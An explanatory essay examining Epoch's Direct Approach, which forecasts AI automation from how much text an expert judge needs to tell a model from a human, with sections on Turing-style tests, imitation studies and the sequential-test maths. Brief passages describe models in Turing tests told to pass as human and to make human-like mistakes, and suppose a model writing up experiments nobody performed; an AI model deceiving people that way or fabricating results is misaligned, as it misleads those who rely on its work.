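# Forecasting when AI can replace human workers from how hard it is to tell apart from human experts

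## The proposal and the ideas it is built from

Anyone who forecasts automation has to decide when a machine does a job well enough to replace a person. Some proposals use a blind comparison, in which a model has reached the level of a human expert at a task when another trained expert, who sees only the work, can no longer tell whether the model or a colleague produced it. The fullest version of this idea is the Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, presented in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). They wanted an upper bound on the computation needed to train a model that could automate a given task.

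Barnett and Besiroglu start from a language model's training loss, which developers routinely record and which measures how badly the model predicts human text. From the loss they work out how far the model's writing differs from human writing, and from that difference how much text a perfect reasoner would have to read to be confident whether a human or the model wrote it. They multiply this length by a factor to allow for human experts being worse at telling the two apart. If the resulting length exceeds that of the task, say a complete scientific paper, an expert cannot reliably identify the model within the task, and Barnett and Besiroglu count the model as competent at it. They then use a fitted formula relating loss to computation to estimate the size of the training run that would produce such a model, and projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate the year in which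 somebody could afford it.

### Measuring the distance between a model and human text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word article is roughly 4,000 tokens. In its basic training, the model learns to predict the next token. Given the words "She poured the tea into the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token the human author actually wrote next. To write text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call a model autoregressive when each piece of its output depends on the pieces before it, which is why the word appears in Barnett and Besiroglu's title.

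The penalty for each prediction is the surprise of the token that came, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model had given it. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, a token with a probability of one eighth costs 3. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these penalties over a large body of text. (Papers on language models mostly use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.)

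Part of this loss would remain even for a flawless predictor, because text is not fully predictable. Barnett (2021), in *Forecasting progress in language models*, illustrates this with coin flips. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can do no better than predict even odds, which gives a loss of 1 bit on every flip. If the coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, the loss for someone who knows this is 0.152 bits on heads and 3.32 bits on tails. The average loss, 0.469 bits per flip, is the coin's entropy, the unpredictability of the source itself.

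Now suppose the predictor believes the wrong probability of heads. Its average penalty, the cross-entropy, then exceeds the entropy by an amount called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the true distribution and q is the predictor's, then H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q), where H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, H(p) is the entropy and D(p‖q) is the KL divergence. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the values in bits per flip are as follows.

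| Predictor's probability of heads | Cross-entropy | Entropy of the coin | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.522 | 0.469 | 0.053 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

The divergence in the last column also measures how quickly an observer could tell two coins apart, and the whole method depends on this second meaning. The smaller the divergence, the more flips the observer needs. Suppose an observer watches the 90% coin and wonders whether it is an 80% coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and each tail multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, or one half. After ten typical flips, nine heads and a tail, the odds have moved from even to only about 1.4 to 1. If the alternative is a fair coin, the same ten flips bring the odds to about 40 to 1.

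A language model's training loss on human writing splits in the same way as the predictor's loss on the coin. One part is the entropy of human text, which is the lowest loss any model could reach. The rest is the KL divergence, which measures how fast evidence accumulates that a passage came from the model and not from a person. Nobody can observe the entropy directly, so Barnett and Besiroglu take it from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text. The law they use, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, has a constant part that no increase in scale removes (the irreducible loss) and a part that shrinks as the model and its training data grow (the reducible loss). They interpret the irreducible loss as the entropy of human text and the reducible loss as the KL divergence.

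The reducible loss shrinks slowly as computation increases. If, for illustration, every hundredfold increase in computation halved it, a model 0.4 above the floor would move to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05, without ever reaching the floor. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for the training of OpenAI's GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Each step is an increase of roughly 70 times, so one halving in the illustration would take slightly more than the increase from one generation to the next.

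### Turing, Feigenbaum and Nilsson

The idea of judging a machine by whether its behaviour passes for human is much older than scaling laws. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" hopeless as phrased, because the answer would depend on how people use the words, and he replaced it with a game. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as with two human players, so his criterion was already a statistical comparison of error rates.

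Liu (2024) explicitly links the Turing test to the Direct Approach in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*. The judge in a Turing test performs a sequential test of two hypotheses, "is human" and "is machine". Under reasonable assumptions, the judge takes twice as long to detect a model with half the reducible loss.

The best models can now pass short versions of the game. In a three-party Turing test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial general intelligence*. A rate that far above one half means that the judges did notice a difference but misread it, since reversing their verdicts would have identified the machine 73% of the time. Five minutes of conversation also gives little evidence of whether a model could take over somebody's job.

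Two decades earlier, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had proposed a harder test. He had spent his career on expert systems, programs that use a large stock of specialist knowledge to reason within one narrow field. Some performed at a world-class level, but by his own account none would have passed Turing's test. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (2003) objected that Turing's judge has to combine many separate abilities into one verdict about humanness. He wanted to test only the quality of reasoning. In his version, the judge and the human player are both members of the US National Academies in a field such as astrophysics, computer science or molecular biology. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one would with a colleague, and then has to say which player is human. The players may keep to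 the field's jargon, so that fluency in everyday language does not decide the outcome. The test covers three fields, with repeated rounds to improve the statistics, and the machine passes if the judge in at least one field cannot reliably identify the human.

This is very nearly the judge that Barnett and Besiroglu have in mind. Feigenbaum also noted that an "ultraintelligent" computer, one well beyond the best people, would fail his test, because the judge would spot it at once when it offered sound theories that no human had yet reached.

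In 2005 Nils Nilsson, another early AI researcher, suggested replacing Turing's test with an "employment test" that did not rely on imitation. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the passage at length. Programs would have to perform jobs that people ordinarily hold, and the measure of progress would be the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of jobs included receptionist, paralegal, computer programmer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor. To colleagues who might find the test far too difficult, he replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the test as more demanding than one in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree.

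Nilsson's test directly measures whether machines can do human jobs, which is what a forecaster of automation cares about. The machines do not have to pass for human workers, any more than a dishwasher does. But the test takes a lot of work to apply, since somebody has to put machines into the jobs and see how they do. Barnett and Besiroglu cite neither Feigenbaum nor Nilsson, but their method can be described as an attempt to reach Nilsson's target by Feigenbaum's procedure. It relies on the premise that a model which experts cannot tell from an expert must be at least as competent as one. Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the method in 2023, gives an example from software. He argues that if nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI produced a code repository, that is enough to show that the AI can program, though an AI might be able to program without meeting that condition.

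The three older tests each define an end point but don't give a date for reaching it. Nilsson's fraction of jobs also measures progress, but a job counts only once a machine can do it acceptably, and the test doesn't show when the next job will follow. To project a date, a forecaster needs a quantity that changes smoothly as models improve.

### The first version, and why Barnett dropped it

Barnett's 2021 post was a first attempt to find one. He used perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy in bits. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. He liked the measure because it is hard for a developer to improve the score without making the model better at English, and because Google's researchers had found that it correlated closely with human ratings of their chatbot Meena.

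Barnett took his threshold for human-level performance from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Shannon's lower figure corresponds to a perplexity of about 10 per word, assuming 5.6 characters per word, the average in one standard benchmark. GPT-3's perplexity was 20.5. Barnett fitted straight lines to the record scores on several benchmarks and noted when each line would cross 0.6 bits per character. One way of fitting gave a median date of June 2022 and a mean of December 2024, with one benchmark as late as 2034. Using other thresholds between 0.4 and 0.8 bits moved the dates by a few years at most. He concluded, with substantial uncertainty, that a "human-level" language model would arrive in the mid-2020s.

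A contributor to *Where is human level on text prediction?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that he listed as further reading, also tried this and estimated that matching human prediction would take 2.2 million times the compute of GPT-3. If the largest projects kept doubling their compute every 3.4 months, they would reach that amount in 2027, which the contributor thought a little unlikely.

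The problem was that "human level" could refer to two different quantities. One was how well people predict the next word. Barnett quoted a human perplexity of about 12, which Shen and colleagues had arrived at in 2017 by having people evaluate generated text. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) later criticized the common comparison of that 12 with GPT-3's 20.5, because the figures came from different collections of text and, much worse, the method behind the human figure was unsound. People are poor at this task, and even a good novelist may be bad at guessing the next word of a stranger's novel. Human prediction is a useless threshold for automation, since models passed it while their longer writing was still incoherent.

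The other possible meaning was the entropy of the text itself, which is what Barnett had extrapolated to. He admitted in the post that a model at that level would technically be superhuman. A straight line reaches that level on a definite date, but a scaling law's curve flattens as it approaches and reaches it only with an infinite model and infinite data. Taken literally, his definition implied that human-level performance requires infinite compute, which cannot be right.

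When Barnett returned to the problem with Besiroglu, he said that the earlier post had glossed over this. The level that matters had to be somewhat above the floor, and the open question was how close to the floor a model had to get. They used the judge again to answer it. A model is close enough when an expert judge would need more text than the task contains to detect the remaining divergence.

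### What Barnett and Besiroglu claimed for it

They argued that if imitating an expert almost perfectly would be enough to automate a task, then the compute needed for that imitation is an upper bound on the compute needed to automate the task. Another method may well need less, and they did not claim that developers would build transformative AI (AI whose wide deployment would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by copying people ever more exactly. They called the bound soft because it depends on a scaling law continuing to hold over many more orders of magnitude and on two quantities they could only guess: how far human judges fall short of ideal ones, and how long a stretch of text a given task requires.

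Barnett and Besiroglu offered a "speculative yet educated guess" and presented their numbers mainly to illustrate how the framework could produce predictions. When Barnett introduced the method online, he said it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting transformative AI, but that existing models of AI timelines were probably worse. Epoch AI also released a web article and a calculator in which users can change the assumptions. In its *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, Epoch asks readers not to treat the output as the creators' all-things-considered view of the date.

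They claimed with some confidence that the framework could be tested. They contrasted it with Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting model, which ties the compute needed for advanced AI to biological quantities such as the size of the brain. They argued that models of that type predict little about any milestone short of human-level AI, so there is nothing to check them against before then. The Direct Approach, by contrast, should apply to any task that a model can learn by predicting sequences. They suggested using it to estimate the compute needed for human-level noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing the estimates with the compute those games actually took. They also designed an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop once they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. They had not yet tested the method empirically when they published.

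## Does being indistinguishable from an expert show competence?

The Direct Approach assumes that if experts cannot tell a model from an expert, the model is at least as good as the expert at the task. Barnett and Besiroglu put it as "indistinguishability implies competence". *Now this is forecasting*, an explainer from the research group Convergence Analysis, identifies this as a crucial assumption. Without it, the amount of text a judge needs to tell the two apart would reflect only style and could not help forecast automation.

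Barnett gave his reason in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the blog post that introduced the method. If a model had a defect, he argued, a judge could exploit the defect to identify it. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If a model lacks an ability that matters for a task, its output will differ somewhere from an expert's.
2. A judge can use that difference to tell the model from the expert.
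3. No judge can reliably tell them apart.
4. So the model lacks no ability that matters for the task.

The logic is valid, and in the ideal case the premises are hard to dispute. If a model gave every answer with the same probability as a doctor would, for every possible patient, it would give the right diagnosis just as often. In practice, "no judge" means no expert of a particular kind, and "reliably" means to some level of confidence after a limited amount of text.

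Barnett and Besiroglu express the limit as a model's k-performance, the average amount of output a given judge needs to reliably tell the model from a human expert. Their example is a chess program that a grandmaster can identify only after 250 moves on average. Nearly all games are shorter than that, so the grandmaster will rarely recognise the program within a single game. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore expect the program to play about as well as a grandmaster, or possibly better.

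An AI can be competent without being indistinguishable from an expert. A superhuman Go program, for example, is easy to recognise because it plays moves that people don't. A judge who spots the machine has therefore learned nothing about whether it can do the work. This is why Barnett and Besiroglu claim only an upper bound on the compute needed. A near-perfect imitator of expert accountants might need far more compute than accountancy requires, because it also has to learn accountants' turns of phrase and typical mistakes, which aren't part of the job.

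### Defects that the judge cannot see

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, restates the premise for comparing two AI systems. System B converses with either another copy of itself or system A pretending to be B, then guesses which. If B does hardly better than chance, Mitropolsky counts A as at least as intelligent as B, because A can do whatever B can do, at least as far as B can evaluate.

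He compares this with pseudorandom numbers in computer science. A fixed rule generates them, yet no test with limited computing power can tell them from truly random ones. Programmers can therefore use them in place of random numbers, for example in encryption. If the encryption failed with pseudorandom numbers but worked with truly random ones, that failure would be a way to tell the two apart.

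The comparison shows how thorough the judge must be for the premise to hold. A pseudorandom generator has to pass every feasible test, including every later use of its numbers. An expert who reads a medical paper at a desk applies far fewer tests. If the paper recommends a wrong but plausible dose, the expert may accept it, and the mistake will be discovered only when somebody treats a patient. So indistinguishability guarantees competence only if the judge can check everything that the later use of the work depends on.

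Barnett and Besiroglu partly address this by allowing the judge tools and unlimited time. A judge who can run a program or repeat an experiment will find many defects that a reader would miss. But they also allow for human judges needing more text than an ideal judge, by a multiple they call the slowdown factor, and this allowance can be large. To be 90% confident, an ideal judge needs odds of 9 to 1, or about 3.2 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. With a slowdown factor of 50, one of the values they plot, a model would pass even though its output contained about 160 bits of evidence against it.

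Such a model may do the job well if the evidence the judge misses is all in its punctuation and word choice, but it may be useless if that evidence is in its calculations. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human picks up every kind of evidence at the same reduced rate, but a real judge could easily notice every odd phrase and overlook every wrong number.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) took open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and trained them further on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet on standard tests of knowledge and programming, the imitation models scored no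 higher than before the extra training, and sometimes lower.

The imitators copied ChatGPT's style, including the opening overview, the list and the closing summary. In one example, both systems explained a machine-learning technique. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitator's was wrong throughout but sounded just as confident. The workers' ratings soon levelled off as imitation data increased, and only a larger underlying model improved them steadily.

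This is not quite a counterexample to Barnett's premise. The workers were choosing the better answer, not trying to identify its author, and they had little time and no specialist knowledge. The standard tests exposed the gap immediately, as we would expect of a stronger judge if the premise is right. Gudibande and colleagues also found that narrow imitation worked when they trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one type of factual question. Its accuracy on such questions rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. The experiment is good evidence that approval from untrained judges shows very little about competence, but weaker evidence about approval from experts.

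*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that a student model trained to imitate a stronger model's step-by-step reasoning can acquire much of its ability, and substantially more than a student trained on final answers alone. Some of this benefit remains even when the stronger model's developer hides the steps. The researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct plausible steps from the questions and answers, and students trained on the reconstructions also reasoned better.

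Human experts mostly publish their results and leave out the failed attempts and discarded ideas behind them, so a model trained on scientific papers has to infer a process it seldom sees. The judge seldom sees that process either. One reader of Barnett's post remarked that equations which describe nature correctly tend to be short, although finding one seems to require keeping a great deal in mind. A judge who sees only the equation has just a dozen symbols from which to tell whether a model or an expert produced it. The length of the finished work can therefore badly understate how long someone must think coherently to produce it.

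A model could also write up an experiment that nobody performed. Barnett simplified research to the single step of writing high-quality papers. He argued that if the papers are good, and not fraudulent or based on manipulated statistics, a process that reliably does research must have produced them. That seems right, but someone has to establish that the papers aren't fraudulent, and even the most skilled reader can't tell from reading a paper whether a table of measurements came from a laboratory.

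### Faults too rare to show

Even a judge who recognises every fault on sight can miss rare ones, because they may not appear in the work the judge sees. Sempere raised a version of this problem in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. Barnett and Besiroglu's derivation assumes that the judge stops with a confidence very close to the chosen threshold, as happens when evidence accumulates in small steps. Sempere pointed out that this assumption fails for a model that is nearly always indistinguishable from a human but occasionally produces something clearly not human, such as the malformed hands in AI-generated images. He didn't expect the assumption to introduce much error into the estimate of how long the judge takes. But rare faults are a serious problem for inferring that a model is competent because it passes the test.

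Suppose a model does a task exactly as an expert would in 999 cases out of 1,000, but fails disastrously in the remaining case, in a way no expert would. The chance that a judge sees no failure depends on how many cases the judge examines.

| Tasks examined | Chance of seeing no failure |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

Over 100 tasks, the model usually looks exactly like an expert. An ideal judge who knows about the possible fault and sees 100 flawless tasks can raise the odds that it is looking at the expert only from even to about 1.1 to 1. The judge would need about 2,200 flawless tasks in a row to reach 90% confidence. If a fault occurs at a rate r, the chance that it doesn't appear in k samples is (1 − r)^k, which stays close to 1 as long as r is well below 1/k, so a model that passes a test of k samples may still have any fault rarer than about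 1 in k.

The training loss is no better at revealing such a fault. In this example, the KL divergence between the expert and the model is about 0.0014 bits per task. If each task is 4,000 tokens long, that is less than a millionth of a bit per token, which would be too small to notice among the many harmless differences between the model and human writers.

How much a rare fault matters depends on how much damage it does. Barnett and Besiroglu's chess program might play just like a grandmaster except for one losing blunder every 250 moves. If a typical game takes it 40 moves, it will blunder in about 15% of games, and its average score against an otherwise equal opponent will fall from 50% to about 43%. The blunders make it somewhat weaker, but it is still a very strong player because each blunder can lose only one game.

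Many jobs have no limit on how much a single failure can cost. If one disaster costs as much as 2,000 tasks bring in, a model that causes one in every 1,000 tasks will lose, on average, twice what it earns. An expert judge who examined 100 of its tasks would probably have approved it.

The natural remedy is to require a larger k for jobs where failures do more damage. Barnett and Besiroglu's framework permits this, but doing so raises the estimate of the compute needed. Their figures are still far too small to rule out rare disasters. Epoch's staff estimate that a transformative model would have to pass over a length of between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens (the 15th and 85th percentiles). Even the larger figure is only about 35 articles of 4,000 tokens each.

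A hospital can hire a surgeon without watching her perform 1,000 operations because it has long experience of other surgeons and knows roughly which faults go with an otherwise good record. Nobody has such experience with a new kind of model, which may do excellent ordinary work and still fail in ways that no human professional would.

### New results and contact with the world

Several readers of Barnett's post doubted whether imitating past work could amount to doing new work. One argued that significant papers go beyond all previous papers, so they are not typical samples from the existing literature, and that the formula might measure only the ability to rehash what people already know. Barnett called this a good point, but replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, not how hard it is to copy the training text exactly. He added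 that models like GPT-3.5 could already produce novel results, such as original poems, which suggested to him that they were learning to do what human writers do.

The poems are weak evidence, because a poem can be new without being a discovery. Another reader proposed a much harder test, in which a model would have to come up with equivalents of Newton's laws of motion using only the information available to Newton before he formulated them. Sempere had a related worry about the mathematical derivation, which treats language as a process whose statistics stay the same over time. He wondered whether texts that contain new scientific discoveries fit that description.

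The main difficulty is which text the loss is measured on. A judge who knows the field could compare a model's papers with this year's best human papers and would notice if the model's never contained a discovery. To that extent, being indistinguishable from an expert does show competence. But Barnett and Besiroglu calculate the distance using a scaling law for general internet text, in which discoveries make up a tiny share of the tokens, so a model can greatly lower its average loss by predicting everything else better.

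One reader asked why the loss on random internet text should equal the loss on scientific papers. Another suspected that developers had already trained their models on all the scientific papers they could get, so further text from elsewhere might reduce the overall loss without adding any scientific ability. Barnett conceded that he had no scaling data for more relevant text, such as scientific work, and said he would like to use it if it existed. Without such data, a low loss is much less direct evidence that a model reasons like a scientist than that it writes like people on the internet.

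Science also requires testing ideas against the world. One reader argued that people spend so much money on scientific equipment because they can't do this by reading. Barnett agreed. He said he was mainly trying to predict when language models would reliably reason at a human level over long sequences, and that such models might not have a large scientific or economic impact straight away. His post had assumed that transformative AI would follow once good artificial reasoners existed, but he now said he had not defended that assumption and found it questionable.

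The reader then speculated that text might not be enough even for the reasoning. A model may be able to learn some patterns only by acting on the world and observing the result, and such training may follow a different scaling law. Barnett again agreed that it might.

Given these concessions, passing the judge would show only that a model can produce the written part of an expert's work to an expert's standard. That is most of a translator's job, but it leaves out an experimental chemist's laboratory work.

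Another commenter noted in 2023 that events outside the text often determine what people write, so a model trained only on text can mistake a coincidence for a cause. He suggested letting models act and observe the results, and expected the fastest progress where this was easy, as in programming and mathematics. His comment looks perceptive now, because a computer can run a program or check a proof in moments, and developers have since relied heavily on such checks to train their models.

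### What judges in Turing tests respond to

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran several Turing tests, including the one GPT-4.5 passed in 2025. In their early version, a judge talked to only one partner for five minutes and decided whether it was a person. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported that judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and took actual humans for human 67% of the time.

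The three-party version is stricter, because the judge talks to a human and a machine side by side and has to choose between them. The results first appeared in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The peer-reviewed account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), covers 1,023 five-minute games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. A typical conversation had eight messages.

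Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B with two prompts each. In the first, they instructed the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it background information such as recent news. In the second, they added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they tested GPT-4o with only the first prompt, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

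| System | Share of games in which the judge chose it as the human |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

The persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%. It gave the model no new knowledge or greater ability to reason, since only the instructions changed. A measure of competence should not rise that much because a model has started using slang. Judges also picked GPT-4o as the human about as often as they picked ELIZA, although GPT-4o can write working programs and explain tax law and ELIZA can do neither.

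*Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024) reports a similar effect in written texts. When the researchers told models to appear as human as possible, readers' ratings of how human the texts seemed rose by 17% to 41%. The same instruction to human writers made no difference.

The judges' reasons help explain the scores. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by citing style, such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. One of the most accurate reasons for judging a player to be human was that the player lacked some piece of knowledge. To pass, a model therefore has to withhold some of its knowledge. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models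 won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games, in which players exchanged nearly three times as many messages. They replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available, with its successor, GPT-5, and gave it the same persona. Judges still mistook the AI for the human in most games with GPT-5 (59%) and Llama (again 56%), but in only 17% of games with ELIZA.

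None of this refutes Barnett and Besiroglu, whose judge is an expert examining expert work. Jones and Bergen's judges were members of the public, and the models had to resemble an ordinary person, whose performance doesn't indicate how well a tax lawyer performs. The judges also had no training or feedback, and the researchers suggest that specialists in AI or psychology might do better. The experiments do establish that people asked "which one is human?" mostly look for social signs, and that these signs vary almost independently of ability. Feigenbaum's version of the test, which uses specialist questions, avoids part of this problem, but a judge could still identify the machine by its tone.

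### Competence that does not look human

Imitating human text is only the earliest stage of a current language model's training, although it was natural to describe a model as an imitator when Barnett and Besiroglu wrote their report. Then, in post-training, developers reward the model for answers that people prefer, or for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. A correct proof is rewarded whether or not a mathematician would have written it that way. Much of the strength of the leading models in mathematics and programming in 2026 comes from this second stage, which does not reward them for resembling a human expert.

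Post-training also often makes a model's writing less human. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models' style with that of human authors across several types of text. The best overall match in English was a version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text. An old OpenAI model without post-training also did very well, including on one dimension of style where most of the others failed. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven post-trained models on five kinds of text and found that none reproduced the mix of linguistic features that human writers use, even when given up to three human examples.

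The effect isn't uniform. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted long dashes and stray formatting symbols, two habits that readers associate with AI, in ten essays from each of two versions of a small Llama model. The version without post-training produced four dashes and 28 formatting features, while the post-trained version produced no dashes and five formatting features. The samples are tiny, but they show that training can remove particular giveaways if it happens to discourage them.

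So a model can become more useful and easier to identify at the same time. This is consistent with the premise, which doesn't require competent models to be indistinguishable, but it undermines distinguishability as a measure of progress. The Direct Approach uses training loss to estimate a model's distance from human text, and that estimate applies to the model before post-training. Post-training may increase the distance while making the model more capable, so a forecaster waiting for the distance to shrink would miss the improvement.

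The upper bound still holds if there is a better method than imitation. If pure imitation with a certain amount of compute would be enough to automate a task, a better method can't raise the requirement, because developers could still use imitation. It can only lower the requirement, which makes the bound looser. Barnett listed among the weaknesses of his approach that the bound might be so far above the true requirement as to be "fairly useless".

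Using the algorithms of 2022, he put a reasonable hard upper bound at about 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and his central estimate of the requirement at 10³⁰ to 10³⁵. The lowest of these figures is about 50,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. An upper bound that high is compatible with automation next year or decades from now. If one accepts the premise and the scaling law, it still gives some reason to doubt that no amount of training on text could ever be enough. But it gives no reason to expect automation to arrive late, so it is a mistake to treat the date when developers reach the bound as a best guess for when automation will arrive.

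A model's training loss, which reflects its distance from human text before post-training, may be better used to help predict its abilities afterwards. Gudibande and colleagues found that a stronger underlying model improved results far more than additional imitation of ChatGPT did, so the quality of pretraining probably limits what post-training can achieve. Making such a forecast would require measuring how much ability post-training adds at each level of loss, by testing the finished models on actual tasks. Barnett had already conceded in his post that such data might ultimately have to replace the interpretation of the loss. In a later discussion with his colleague Ege Erdil, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he expected much of the further progress to come from more compute and data, especially in post-training.

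## How much text an ideal judge needs

To forecast from the training loss, Barnett and Besiroglu must first convert it into a k-performance, the average length of output a judge needs to recognise the model. Nobody can calculate this for a real judge, such as the grandmaster who needed 250 moves in their chess example, so they begin with an ideal judge. This judge knows exactly how likely the human and the model each are to produce any given token, and updates by Bayes' rule. For this judge, k-performance depends only on the KL divergence per token and the confidence the judge wants before giving a verdict.

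### Reading one token at a time

The judge receives a text that is equally likely to come from the human or the model, and reads it token by token. For each token, the judge divides the probability that the human would have written it, given the preceding text, by the probability that the model would have. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the evidence from that token. If the human was twice as likely to write it, the judge adds ln 2, or 0.69, to a running total. If the model was three times as likely, the judge subtracts ln 3, or 1.10. Liu points out that the judge needs only these ratios, not the probabilities themselves. For example, someone can know that a colleague says "cat" twice as often as another person does without knowing how often either of them says it.

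Because the odds start out even, the running total is the logarithm of the current odds that a human wrote the text. A judge who wants 90% confidence stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction, at a total of +2.20 or −2.20. The statistician Abraham Wald devised this procedure in the 1940s and called it the sequential probability ratio test. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) restates the theorem that, if the observations are independent, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. The ideal judge's average is therefore the minimum for any judge with error rates as low.

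The average length can be derived in four steps. Let p be the human's distribution, q the model's distribution, and e the error rate the judge accepts (0.1 for 90% confidence).

1. When a human is writing, each token changes the total by ln(p/q). The average change is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible tokens, which is the KL divergence D. The total therefore drifts upwards by D per token.
2. The average total when the judge stops equals D times the average number of tokens read. This is Wald's identity, and it holds even though the stopping point depends on the text.
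3. The thresholds lie at plus and minus ln((1 − e)/e). Assume that the judge stops exactly at one of them. The total ends at the correct threshold with probability 1 − e and at the wrong one with probability e, so its average at the end is (1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e).
4. Dividing by D gives the average number of tokens:

E[K] ≈ (1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e) / D

At 90% confidence the numerator is 0.8 × 2.197, so the judge needs about 1.76/D tokens. Liu estimates D at 0.14 nats per token for GPT-4, which gives about 13 tokens, or roughly ten words. The next table shows how this number of tokens changes with D and the required confidence.

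| Confidence | Numerator | Tokens if D = 0.14 | Tokens if D = 0.07 | Tokens if D = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 0.55 | 4 | 8 | 550 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 13 | 25 | 1,760 |
| 95% | 2.65 | 19 | 38 | 2,650 |
| 99% | 4.50 | 32 | 64 | 4,500 |

Halving the divergence doubles the length. The choice of confidence is arbitrary but matters less, since going from 90% to 99% multiplies the length by only 2.6. For a model to last through a 4,000-token article at 90% confidence, D would have to fall to about 0.00044, some 320 times below Liu's figure for GPT-4. (Human judges are slower than the ideal one, which relaxes this requirement considerably.)

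Liu uses a simpler rule, ln 10 divided by D, which gives 16 tokens for GPT-4. The results differ partly because Liu's judge waits for odds of 10 to 1, but mostly because the rule ignores trials in which the total reaches the wrong threshold first. With those trials included, the answer for odds of 10 to 1 is 13.5 tokens.

Barnett and Besiroglu's derivation has two misprints. One line of their appendix uses the logarithm of the confidence level where their thresholds require the logarithm of the odds. As printed, that line implies that the judge could identify GPT-4 in less than one token. Their final formula for text written by the model also has a stray minus sign, which makes the length negative. Neither misprint affects the formula above, which follows from the thresholds they state. Barnett had warned in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that the report might contain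 errors.

### Why single trials vary so much

The running total moves unevenly towards a threshold. Most tokens are about as likely from one author as from the other, while some are evidence for the human and others for the model. The drift is the small average of all these contributions. Liu compares the total to a random walk with drift, whose ups and downs would keep a judge in suspense.

The divergence D determines roughly how much Z, the evidence from one token, fluctuates. When a human is writing, the average of e^(−Z) is the sum of p × (q/p), which equals 1 because it is the sum of the model's probabilities. If the steps are small, e^(−Z) is close to 1 − Z + Z²/2, so the average of Z² is about twice the average of Z, or 2D. A typical step is therefore about √(2D). When D is 0.14, a typical step is 0.53, nearly four times the drift. When D is 0.001, it is about 0.045, or 45 times the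 drift. So the closer a model comes to human text, the larger the noise in each token is relative to the signal.

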